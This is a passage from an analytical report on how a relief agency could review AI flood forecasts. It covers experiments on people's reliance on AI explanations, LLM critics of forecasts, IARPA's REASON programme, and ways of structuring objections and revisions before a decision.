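Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but did not open any. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so this comparison could overstate the benefit of reading the sources. The links were also all genuine and mostly accurate, so the benefit could be smaller for citations like those Onweller and colleagues tested, many of which did not support the claims attached to them.

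*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which the evidence mattered most to participants, whether or not they also saw explanations. Participants also used the explanations to judge where the AI might be less reliable. The paper concludes that showing evidence with the AI's output can substantially increase how much people engage with sources, compared with the usual links.

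Some of the explanations that Kim and colleagues used contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3 per cent of the time when it was consistent. Contradictions therefore seem to help readers reject wrong answers, though participants still accepted most of them.

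Only three explanations were contradictory, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference. All three accompanied wrong answers, so it is unclear whether a contradiction would also make people less likely to accept a right one.

### Arguments for one side and for both

Arguments can change people's judgements even when they contain no new evidence. For *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), of possible answers to everyday questions. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was a bedroom. The argument against it was that people in many households share bedrooms.

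The table shows how ratings changed compared with seeing no argument. The two figures in each cell are for questions about social situations and for general common-sense questions.

| Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

Surprisingly, arguments for right answers lowered the ratings of those answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers may conclude that it is merely plausible.

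Showing both sides also had the drawback of narrowing the gap between people's ratings of right and wrong answers on questions they could already judge well. Without arguments, people rated right answers 1.77 points above wrong ones on the social questions and 1.94 points above them on the others. With both arguments, those gaps shrank to 0.97 and 1.46 points.

Two-sided arguments may be more useful when readers can't judge the answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge whether AI answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Half of the answers were correct. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems.

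| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

Participants were equally accurate whether they read the full reasoning or the two-sided arguments, but those who read the full reasoning accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect. A reviewer who asks for the chain of thought to look for hidden influences should therefore expect it to also be persuasive.

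Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The measured differences favour that conclusion but are too imprecise to establish it. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups' rejection rates has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Even the largest gap, between 53 and 42 per cent, is less than two standard errors.

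In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two-sided arguments on 192 people, using questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants gave a probability for each answer, talked to the model and then revised their probability. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

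The arguments reduced deference to the model. Participants who read them multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 2.9 on average, compared with about 5.0 for those who did not. In an exploratory analysis, readers of both arguments were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. However, they were not significantly more accurate overall (73 per cent, compared with 69), and neither group beat the model's 75 per cent.

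The group that read both arguments also had a worse Brier score, 0.376 against 0.329. Their accuracy was similar, but they were less confident in a model that was right three times out of four. The agency could therefore give its reviewer arguments for both sides to help find errors, but it shouldn't lower the published probability just because those arguments made the reviewer less confident.

### Research after seeing the answer

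In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could correct a model by doing their own research. Each of 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions on the same subjects. They gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes searching online. By the end, they had become more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

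The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. Participants may have become more confident in the answer whenever they found support for any claim in its explanation. The same could happen to a reviewer who checks a record's citations. Confirming that the gauge reads 4.2 metres and that the reservoir is nearly full might make a forecast of 0.70 seem better supported, even if the software weighed those facts wrongly.

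Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions written by the model. The list did not improve their accuracy, and experts judged only about 40 per cent of the questions likely to help. Ten other people did their research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73 per cent, about the same as the others. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, but two others did worse than nearly everyone. This group was small and not randomly assigned, so the result is only weak evidence that some researchers do better without an AI answer.

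Reviewers who write down an estimate before seeing the forecast may still be swayed by it. Participants in both experiments did this and moved towards the model's wrong answers anyway. But their first estimates were mostly little better than guesses, and an estimate made after proper research might be harder to change.

In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82 per cent of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36 per cent of the time when they were most confident. A reviewer's confidence can lead them to reject right forecasts as well as wrong ones.

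### Features to include in a record

The table rates how well these experiments support including each feature in a record to help reviewers reject wrong forecasts.

| Feature | Support | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sources that the reader can open | Moderate | Kim and colleagues used only genuine, mostly accurate sources |
| Arguments for each possible answer | Limited | They may blur judgement on questions the reader already understands |
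| Reasoning steps that the reader can check on the page | Limited | They helped with logic questions, and nobody has tested them on forecasts |
| Contradictions pointed out to the reader | Plausible | Readers in the experiment had to notice them unaided |
| Quoted evidence beside each claim | Plausible | More engagement with sources may not mean better judgement |
| The reviewer's own researched estimate, made before seeing the forecast | Plausible | The only evidence is from a group of ten |

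Persuasive prose does not belong on the list. Raters in the forecasting tournament preferred longer rationales, but readers' preferences are a poor guide to what helps them find errors.

The agency might do best with two versions of the record, one for the decision-maker and one for the reviewer. A decision-maker who will mostly follow the software can benefit from an explanation, because accepting more right answers raises overall accuracy when the software is usually right. The reviewer's version could start with the question, the evidence and the arguments for each hypothesis, and put the probability and its justification on a second page. This order would let the reviewer form a view before reading the case for the software's answer, though no experiment has tested it with forecast records.

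### How far this applies to expert reviewers

Most of these experiments deliberately used questions that participants could not answer well alone. A dam engineer reading the agency's record would know its subject much better and could check claims that an online participant would have to take on trust. Experts should therefore recover from more errors, at least in their own field.

Recchia and colleagues found signs of this when they reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. On factual questions, participants may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This advantage should shrink as models learn more, though it may last longer for local knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the current state of a river channel.

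Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent bias. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study that observed confirmation bias when AI was introduced into computational pathology. Methods that help novices may help professionals less, as in the 2004 test of analysis of competing hypotheses.

The reviewer's task also differs from the participants'. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues spent little more than a minute on each question, while the agency's reviewer has two days. Participants also had to choose or judge an answer, and nobody told them to list the faults in an explanation. Listing faults might make people read more critically. On the other hand, the AI in these experiments was wrong at least a quarter of the time on average, and a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake may become less watchful.

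Finally, all of these experiments used questions with known answers, so each answer could be marked right or wrong, unlike a forecast of 0.70. In a closer test, researchers would plant faults in forecast records, such as an outdated gauge reading, a report counted twice or a missing assumption about the dam, and ask hydrologists to review the records in different formats. The researchers would then count the planted faults the hydrologists found and the sound entries they wrongly challenged.

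## Software that criticises draft forecasts

Readers in those experiments typically missed about half of the AI's errors, and often more. A second program could read the draft record before the reviewer does and list its likely faults. Such a critic is usually a language model told to look for weaknesses, so it can make mistakes too.

### What a critic receives and returns

The critic needs the question, the draft record and its source texts. With only the draft, it could detect that two figures conflict, but not that a summary had left out half of the dam operator's notice. If it can also search for documents, it may find evidence that the forecaster missed.

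A useful objection identifies the entry at fault, the type of fault and a possible repair. "The forecast seems overconfident" does none of this, so the forecaster can't answer it or act on it. A critic of the relief agency's flood forecast of 0.375 might return these objections:

| Type | Entry | Objection | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Assumption that the dam's gates stay shut | The only support is a notice from Monday that allows for a release | Ask the operator what inflow would make them open the gates |
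| Weak inference | Ratio of 0.8 for spare reservoir capacity | The reservoir is almost full, so it may hold back very little water | Recalculate with a ratio of 1 |
| Unstated assumption | Base probability of 0.20 | Counting all 40 storms assumes that the river started about as high each time as it is now | Count only storms that began with the gauge near 4.2 metres |
| Neglected alternative | List of hypotheses | The storm crosses the valley or passes to the north, but no hypothesis has it passing to the south | Ask the weather service whether a southern track is possible |

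The agency can test the weak inference immediately. If it sets the ratio for the reservoir to 1, the odds are 0.25 × 2.0 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the forecast rises from 0.375 to 0.43. The other three repairs need new information. Any of the objections could also be mistaken. For example, the weather service may already have ruled out a southern track.

### REASON and the choice to comment without writing

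In its REASON programme, IARPA planned software that would comment on intelligence analysts' drafts. IARPA's programme page, *REASON*, compares the software to an automatic grammar checker, but one that examines evidence and reasoning rather than grammar. An analyst would write a draft in a word processor, press a button and receive comments. An official notice reproduced by SAM Daily (2023) describes weak reasoning as reasoning that either fails to substantiate a judgement or contains logical flaws.

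Steven Rieber, the programme's manager, had previously trained analysts in structured techniques and found that many were too busy to use them. In an interview for DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, he described an analyst who lowers her confidence in a claim after learning from a comment that an overlooked report contains evidence against it.

Rieber also explained why the software should not write the reports. A program that did so would have to be nearly perfect, whereas an analyst can discard a bad comment. This is a good reason to start with comments, but the analyst still has to spend time rejecting bad ones, and may accept one that makes a sound report worse.

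The CIA has since used AI to produce a report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Rieber had thought high-quality reports of this kind were a long way off, and the announcement is not evidence that this one was good. The CIA also plans AI assistants that will help analysts draft assessments and verify findings, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

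### How IARPA planned to test the comments

In its 2023 answers to prospective bidders, IARPA divided the work into three tasks. For the first, a system searches a collection that includes at least 25 years of output from at least 20 major news outlets. It finds up to eight pieces of evidence that the draft does not cite and lists the most useful first. For the second, it identifies up to eight strengths or weaknesses in the draft's reasoning. For the third, it writes comments that help the analyst improve the draft.

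Each test cycle has about 25 problems per task. Cooper (2023), in a trade report on the original call for proposals, put the number at about 20 and said each problem consisted of a draft report and an analytic question. Cooper also mentioned three phases, but Rieber described two, lasting 24 and 18 months.

A team independent of the developers writes the problems and marks the answers. For the evidence task, the testers first search the collection by hand, then add any better items the systems find. IARPA also promised not to penalise a system for identifying a valid weakness missing from the testers' list. Without these rules, the testers could mistake an original objection for a false one.

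The order of the evidence affects the score. IARPA chose a variant of discounted cumulative gain, a measure from research on search engines, and left the exact formula to a later test plan. In a common version, an item in position i with relevance r adds:

r / log₂(i + 1)

A system earns more credit for relevant evidence when it lists that evidence early. An item with a relevance of 3 adds 3 points in first place but only 0.95 in eighth. The testers compare the list's total with that of the best possible list, and they discount items that repeat earlier ones.

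One bidder asked whether a system could also suggest evidence outside the collection that would strengthen or weaken the report if someone found it. IARPA answered that responses to the test problems could cite only items in the collection. This makes marking easier, but it excludes from the evidence task the objection that nobody has called the dam operator, which could matter a great deal in the flood case.

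Each phase also includes a final exam in which individuals write reports and can use the software. Raters then grade the reports on six of the standards in ICD 203: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. IARPA wanted systems to distinguish good reasoning from merely well-written or persuasive text. The raters will have to make the same distinction, but people who rated rationales in the forecasting tournament were poor at recognising accurate forecasts.

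It is not publicly known whether REASON worked. The call for proposals closed in May 2023, and as of February 2026 IARPA's programme page listed no selected teams or results. No evaluation appears to have been published elsewhere. Even if work had begun as soon as the call closed, the two phases would have lasted until November 2026, so the absence of final results is not a sign of failure. Some results may also remain secret, because the plan included tests on classified data that the developers could not see.

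### The Forecast Critic

Published results exist for a simpler kind of critic. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could spot bad numerical forecasts by looking at graphs. Large retailers forecast demand for millions of products, too many for people to check by eye. Each graph showed past values in black and the forecast in blue. The model judged the forecast reasonable or unreasonable and explained why in a sentence or two.

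The main tests each used 500 graphs of artificial data. The researchers had altered the forecast in half of them by moving it up or down, changing its slope, stretching or squeezing its cycles, or adding false spikes. They discarded the mildest quarter of the altered forecasts so that the remaining faults would be visible.

They scored the models with F1, the measure that researchers also use for causal links. Here precision is the share of flagged forecasts that really are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty forecasts that the critic flags:

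F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Bhan and colleagues also calculated F1 for recognising sound forecasts and averaged the two scores. On a test that mixed all four kinds of alteration, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.88 and a human expert scored 0.97. The human score comes from one person, so another expert might score higher or lower.

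The best models scored above 0.9 on altered slopes but had trouble with stretched or squeezed cycles, which the expert found easy. Claude 4.0 Opus, a newer and generally more capable model, did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All five models date from 2025, so these scores may not hold for current ones, but the Opus result is still a reason to test each new model as a critic instead of assuming it will be better.

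### Precision when faults are rare

Half of the forecasts in the artificial tests were faulty, which makes precision look better than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose a critic catches 88 per cent of faulty forecasts and wrongly flags 12 per cent of sound ones. With 250 of each, it flags 220 faulty forecasts and 30 sound ones:

precision = 220 / 250 = 0.88

Now suppose that only 50 forecasts in 1,000 are faulty. The same critic flags 44 of them, along with 114 of the 950 sound ones:

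precision = 44 / 158 = 0.28

Recall is still 0.88, but nearly three-quarters of the warnings are now false. A reviewer who gets many false warnings may stop reading the warnings carefully.

Bhan and colleagues also tested the models on real sales forecasts for 1,000 products. With the original instructions, the models flagged the vast majority of the forecasts as unreasonable. When instructed to flag only obvious errors, they flagged fewer, but large differences between models remained. The last column compares the median error of flagged and unflagged forecasts, measured against actual sales.

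| Model | Forecasts flagged | Extra error in flagged forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.0 Opus | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 74% |

Flagged forecasts were worse on average for every model, so the flags were informative. Of the three models, the one that flagged the fewest forecasts also flagged the worst ones, although Llama's figure is based on only about 20 forecasts. Flagging fewer forecasts also leaves more bad ones unflagged, and every model failed to flag some forecasts with very large errors. Precision and recall can't be calculated here because there is no clear line between a bad real forecast and a good one that was unlucky.

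Critics of text involve the same trade-off. If a record had 100 citations and ten were bad, the most lenient and the strictest of the citation checkers that Goo and colleagues compared would do roughly this:

| Checker | Bad citations caught | Good citations flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 9 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Strict | 10 | 68 | 0.13 | 0.97 |

The lenient checker has the higher F1 score, 0.44 against 0.22, but F1 weights precision and recall equally, which the agency might not want to do. If a reviewer can dismiss a false warning in two minutes, dismissing 68 takes a little over two hours. That may be worthwhile when a missed error could leave a town without supplies. A retailer with millions of forecasts would need a checker with much higher precision.

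### Why a false assumption is harder to find than an odd curve

The altered graphs contained almost everything a critic needed to find the fault, because a bad forecast visibly departed from the black line showing how the quantity had behaved. But a false assumption can look exactly like a true one. The entry "the dam's gates stay shut until the end of Monday" reads the same whether or not the operator is about to open them. To find the error, the critic needs information from outside the record, which may not be written down anywhere.

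An unstated assumption is even harder to catch, because the record has no entry to examine. Bhan and colleagues tested something similar by giving the models the dates of upcoming sales promotions. A forecast was unreasonable if it had a spike for a promotion when past promotions had not raised sales, or no spike when they had. The best model scored 0.84 overall. All the models did worst on missing spikes, even though they were given the promotion date and a graph showing the earlier spikes.

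The forecaster's argument for a false assumption can also make it harder to notice. A forecast record may contain three sensible reasons why the gates will stay shut, whereas the altered graphs had no text justifying their strange curves. A score of 0.88 on graphs is therefore not a good estimate of how many false assumptions a critic would find in a forecast record. Planting false assumptions in records would give a better estimate.

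### Invented and trivial objections

A program instructed to find faults may report some even when the record is sound. For example, it might report that the gauge reading is a day old even though the water service took it that morning. In the retail study, one model flagged a reasonable forecast because of a single spike in the past data.

The agency can automatically filter out some invented objections by requiring each one to quote the entry it disputes and the source that contradicts it. Ordinary code can then check that both quotations exist. This would catch an objection to something the record does not contain, but not one based on a misreading of a real passage.

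The instructions should also allow the critic to return no objections. IARPA expected systems in REASON to report when they found no further evidence that added to the draft. The agency using the critic can test it on records that experts have already checked thoroughly. If it returns eight objections to these records, as it does to every other, the number of objections is a poor guide to a draft's quality.

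Trivial objections are a different problem because they may be correct. The gauge reading may lack a second decimal place, or the record may use two names for the same road. If the critic lists twenty such points and also notes that the dam operator's notice is outdated, a reviewer may stop reading before reaching the note about the dam. Limiting the list to eight objections, as IARPA did, helps only if the critic puts the serious ones first.

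If the record includes the calculation behind its probability, the software can rank objections by how much fixing each one would change the forecast. Changing the reservoir's ratio moves the flood forecast by about five percentage points, while correcting the road's name doesn't change it. If an objection needs new information, the software can reverse the disputed assumption and forecast again. The ranking should also include anything that would change the decision without changing the forecast, such as the road flooding before the trucks can get through.

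### Blind spots that critic and author share

If the same language model writes a forecast and criticises it, the critique may miss errors caused by the model's own false assumptions. For example, its forecast could wrongly assume that reservoirs always have spare capacity before a storm, and its critique could fail to flag this. The reviewer might then examine the record less carefully because it had passed a check.

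A model can still catch some of its own mistakes when the task changes. In Zyskind's test, the models rejected most of their own wrong descriptions of earlier papers when they checked each paper separately, with the source available and a narrow question to answer. This suggests that a critic from the same model can be useful for checking claims against documents. It gives less reason to expect the critic to catch errors that no document in the record contradicts.

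Using a different model should help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. The models in the retail study came from Anthropic and Meta, and all of them had the most trouble with missing promotional spikes. Models from different developers may learn from much of the same text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people with separate sources of information.

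The agency can measure the overlap by planting faults in old records. Suppose it plants 40, and the first model misses 12 of them and the second misses 10. If their mistakes were independent, the number that both miss would be about:

40 × (12/40) × (10/40) = 3

The second model would then find nine of the 12 faults that the first had missed. But if both models miss the same nine faults, the second finds only three of the 12. Each model's recall is the same in both cases (0.70 for the first and 0.75 for the second), so the difference would not show in their separate scores.

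The faults that both language models miss also show where the agency needs a person. If these faults mostly concern local conditions, such as the state of the river channel, an engineer who can go and look is likely to help more than a third language model.

### Testing whether comments lead to revisions

Even a correct objection has no effect if the forecaster ignores it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a large randomised trial of automated comments on human writing. At ICLR 2025, an AI conference that received 11,603 papers, software commented on experts' reviews of the submitted papers. The organisers wanted fewer reviews with little useful content, so they aimed the comments at three common kinds of problem.

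When a reviewer submitted a review that the trial had randomly selected for feedback, the software generated comments and posted them about an hour later. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see them. Reviewers knew that a language model had written the comments. They could revise their reviews or ignore the advice, and the software did not edit the reviews itself. It gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, while the reviews of some papers received none.

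The comparison group is needed because people also revise their work for other reasons. Suppose the agency tries the same design, and its officers revise 35 of 100 drafts that receive comments and 15 of 100 that don't. Without the second group, the agency might attribute all 35 revisions to the comments. The comparison would attribute only about 20 to them, with a margin of error of about 12 either way.

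A count of revisions doesn't show whether the drafts improved. An officer might add "possibly" to a claim to satisfy a comment, without checking whether the claim is true. Planting faults in the drafts would help here too, because evaluators could count how many faults the officers correct and how many sound entries they make worse.

Results from conference reviews may also not apply to forecasts. A reviewer can often fix a vague remark by explaining what they meant, since they already have the information. But an officer who learns that the assumption about the dam's gates is untested has to call the operator, and may not get an answer before noon on Friday.

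## How objections change a forecast before the decision

A sound objection can reach the relief agency and still have no effect. The officer who takes the call may forget to pass it on, or may knock a few points off the probability by feel. With the decision due at noon on Friday, the agency could use a timetable like this:

1. Wednesday, 4 pm: the agency freezes the record, along with the rule it will use to decide.
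2. Wednesday evening: reviewers read the question and the evidence, and write down their own probabilities before they see the software's.
3. Thursday, noon: reviewers send in their objections, each attached to a named part of the record.
4. Thursday evening: the officer responsible for the forecast replies to every objection.
5. Friday, 9 am: the software recalculates the forecast with the accepted changes.
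6. Friday, 10 am: the decision-maker receives the original and the revised version together.

### The reason for each step

Freezing the record gives everyone the same text to criticise. Thursday's weather bulletin may still change the forecast, but the agency should save that change as a separate version so that people can tell afterwards whether the bulletin or the review changed the number. The frozen record should also include the decision rule, because someone who dislikes the answer could otherwise change the threshold.

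The reviewers' own probabilities are useful because their errors are partly separate from the software's. Yaniv et al. (2012) treat an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Averaging several estimates shrinks the random errors but not any bias they share, and reviewers who start from the software's 0.375 will take on its errors too. Recchia and colleagues found that people drift towards a model's answer even after writing down their own, so the agency should keep the reviewers' first figures on file. When the figures differ widely, for example if a river engineer writes 0.15, the officer can look for the source of the disagreement by asking which entry she would change.

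People who object have to say which entry they dispute or what missing entry they would add, just as the software critic does, so that the agency can recalculate the forecast.

The officer can accept the objection, reject it with a reason or leave it open. This stops the officer from answering only the easy objections. If no reply arrives by the deadline, the objection stays open rather than counting as rejected, so that the officer isn't rewarded for being slow. The decision-maker then sees the forecast calculated both with the objection accepted and with it rejected.

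Recalculating the forecast after an objection is accepted changes it by as much as the record implies, which may be more than the officer would like. The recalculation takes a few multiplications if the software calculates its forecast from odds, and repeated runs if it writes a probability directly.

Keeping both the original and revised forecasts lets the agency test whether the reviews improve accuracy. If the revised forecasts don't have better Brier scores over a few hundred questions, the reviews are probably taking up time without improving the forecasts.

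### The threshold for sending the supplies

Suppose that moving the supplies costs 1 million, including the risk to other districts of an empty depot. If the town floods, having the supplies there prevents a loss of 4 million. If p is the chance of a flood:

average gain from sending = p × 4 million − 1 million

The gain is positive when p is above 0.25. At the software's forecast of 0.375, sending gains 0.5 million on average, so the agency should send. An agency that cares more about avoiding a disaster than about saving the same sum elsewhere would use a lower threshold.

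Reviewers can object to these figures as well as to the forecast, for example by pointing out that the road to the town floods before the town does. If that stops the trucks in one flood out of five, the prevented loss averages 3.2 million and the threshold rises to 1/3.2, or 0.31.

### Two objections that matter only together

The software had treated the saturated ground (a likelihood ratio of 2.0) and the rain forecast (1.5) as separate factors. On Thursday a meteorologist objects that they have the same cause, because the stalled weather system that soaked the ground is also steering the storm towards the upper valley. Past storms on saturated ground probably often came from such systems, so the ratio of 2.0 may already include some of the extra rain. She proposes merging the two factors at 2.0:

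odds = 0.25 × 2.0 × 0.8 = 0.40

probability = 0.40 / 1.40 = 0.286

The officer replies that the merged ratio should be higher, since heavy rain runs off wet ground. Both arguments are reasonable, and the archive has no counts for the rain forecast to test them against. But the forecast stays above 0.25 for any merged ratio above 1.67, so the decision is the same whichever argument is right.

The river engineer takes up the software critic's objection to the base probability of 0.20. Several of the eight floods in the archive began with the river already above five metres, and the gauge now reads 4.2. She counts only the 20 storms that began within half a metre of that level, and finds that three of them brought the river to six metres, which gives a base probability of 0.15. With the merged factors:

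odds = (0.15 / 0.85) × 2.0 × 0.8 = 0.282

probability = 0.282 / 1.282 = 0.220

The forecast is now below the threshold, which reverses the decision. The table shows that the lower base probability alone would not have reversed it. The last column also includes the software critic's objection that the reservoir is too full to hold back much water, which changes the reservoir's ratio from 0.8 to 1.

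| Objections accepted | Forecast | Forecast with the reservoir's ratio at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.375 | 0.429 |
| Shared cause | 0.286 | 0.333 |
| Lower base probability | 0.298 | 0.346 |
| Both | 0.220 | 0.261 |

Only one of the eight combinations falls below 0.25. The reservoir objection determines whether the trucks leave once the agency has accepted the other two. An agency that tested each objection alone would conclude that none of them mattered, and it might also ignore the reservoir because that objection raises a forecast that was already high enough. The software should therefore recalculate the forecast for combinations of open objections. Even ten objections have only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can work through in moments.

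The agency can estimate how much an answer is worth. Suppose it has accepted the shared cause, still uses 0.8 for the reservoir, and thinks the two base probabilities are equally likely to be right. Sending the supplies gains about 143,000 on average if the base is 0.20 and loses about 119,000 if it is 0.15, so sending them without checking gains about 12,000 on average. If someone first finds out which base is right, the agency sends the supplies only if it is 0.20, and gains about 71,000 on average. The answer is therefore worth about 60,000, far more than an afternoon with the archive costs. Settling the argument about the shared cause in the original record is worth nothing, because the agency would send the supplies either way.

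That afternoon should be spent checking which storms near the edge of the engineer's group belong in it. If a storm that caused no flood should be replaced by one that did, the count becomes four in 20, the base returns to 0.20 and the agency sends. The 2.0 ratio for saturated ground still comes from all 40 storms, because the group is too small to recalculate it reliably, and the record should include this.

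An objection deserves time if it could change the decision, alone or with others, and if someone can settle it before the deadline. The size of its effect on the probability is a poor guide to its priority. If the decision changes at a probability of 0.25, for example, an objection that moves the forecast from 0.80 to 0.60 can wait, but one that moves it from 0.26 to 0.24 may need to be settled first.

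### When discussion improves forecasts and when it only produces agreement

Reviewers could also discuss the case and revise their own probabilities. The Delphi method is a controlled form of this that researchers have long studied. According to *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2015), it has four components: panellists answer anonymously, they can change their answers over several rounds, they receive controlled feedback about the group's answers between rounds, and an average or median becomes the group's answer.

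The feedback can be numbers, reasons or both. The same paper reports a 2005 experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback of either statistics or arguments improved accuracy compared with no feedback. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend giving panellists the average or median estimate and everyone's reasons.

More agreement isn't evidence of more accuracy. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that Delphi panellists still face some pressure to agree. Panellists may also treat another member's confidence as a sign of status, even when it is a poor guide to expertise. Meijering and Tobi (2016) compared drop-out, changes of opinion and growth in agreement between experts who received only reasons and experts who also received summary statistics. None of these measures can show which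 kind of feedback led to better answers.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested groups of three language models on 202 forecasting tournament questions with known outcomes. Each model made a forecast alone, received all three forecasts with their reasons, and then made a second forecast. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and others used three copies of one model. The models in a group received either the same background information or different parts of it.

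The table gives the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome. Lower is better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.693. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a change at least as large.

| Group | Before | After | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 1.7% |
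| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 18% |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 14% |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 72% |

Groups of different models improved by about 4 per cent, but groups of copies of one model did not improve. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies share the same errors, so exchanging reasons gives them no independent view. The evidence is modest because they ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. A common correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, and even the clearest result does not meet that threshold. The background information had also not made the first forecasts detectably more accurate, so the exchanged reasons may have contained little useful information.

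Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, designed their study around giving forecasters different evidence. They had up to 30 documents for each of 375 prediction-market questions. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini each read the most relevant half, and the researchers divided the rest among them. Each copy made a forecast, exchanged forecasts and reasons with the others, and then forecast again.

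| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No exchange | 0.206 |
| One exchange | 0.178 |
| Two exchanges | 0.196 |
| One exchange, without reasons | 0.211 |
| One exchange, every copy reads all the documents | 0.193 |

One exchange helped, but a second undid most of the gain. Li and colleagues think that by then the copies had shared most of what they knew and were only converging. Leaving out the reasons removed the whole benefit. Numbers alone can still add information, although Li and colleagues argue that they can't. If one reviewer has read the dam operator's notice and forecasts 0.7, the others can infer from her forecast that she knows something they don't. This may be why statistics helped in the 2005 experiment.

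These differences are less certain than they look in the table. In a separate comparison with three runs per model, what appears to be the same model averaged 0.208 without an exchange and 0.189 with one, and the score with an exchange varied by about 0.009 between runs. The score of 0.178 was therefore somewhat lucky, and the gap between 0.178 and 0.193 could be mostly chance. The benefit of an exchange is better supported, because DeepSeek-V3.2 also improved, from 0.184 to 0.163, and a smaller Llama model improved slightly.

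The copies came to agree much more in every version the researchers measured. When they had all read everything, the variance of their forecasts fell by about 90 per cent after one exchange. When each also had its own less relevant documents, it fell by 73 per cent. Part of the gain in accuracy came from giving more weight to forecasts further from 0.5, since equal weights scored only 0.196. This weighting could backfire with people if, as Bolger and Wright warn, confidence reflects status.

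For the flood, this evidence favours choosing reviewers who know different things. The meteorologist and the engineer could each start from the shared record and their own archive, then exchange reasons once. Three officers who have read the same summary would probably agree sooner, but the decision-maker would learn little from their agreement.

### A log of every revision

Once people start changing a forecast, the record needs to list the changes. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps such a list. A statistical model first predicts a series of numbers, such as daily ticket sales. A language model then adjusts the prediction for things the past figures don't show, such as a holiday that falls on different dates each year.

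The software holds a table with the date, the actual past value, the original forecast and the revised forecast, and it lets the language model edit only the revised forecast. The model can't type in a whole new series. It has to choose a permitted operation, such as multiplying a range of dates by a number or replacing the values on particular days. The software rejects changes outside the forecast period and may reject duplicate or conflicting ones. Each accepted change goes into a log, as in this condensed example from a Chinese air route:

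| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Qingming holiday |
| Date | 6 April 2026 |
| Change | Multiply the forecast by 0.65 |
| Reason | The original forecast of 1,327 is close to a normal weekday and leaves out the holiday |
| Evidence | Sales on 6 April 2025, also in the holiday, were 850; nearby normal weekdays averaged 1,308 |
| Confidence | 0.7 |

A reviewer can confirm that 850/1,308 is 0.65. The reviewer can also check a calendar and find a possible fault, because 6 April was a Sunday in 2025 and a Monday in 2026. Sales on this route follow a weekly pattern, so part of the drop may have been an ordinary weekend effect. Comparing that Sunday with other Sundays would correct for this. If the software had published only the revised figure of 863, nobody could have raised this objection.

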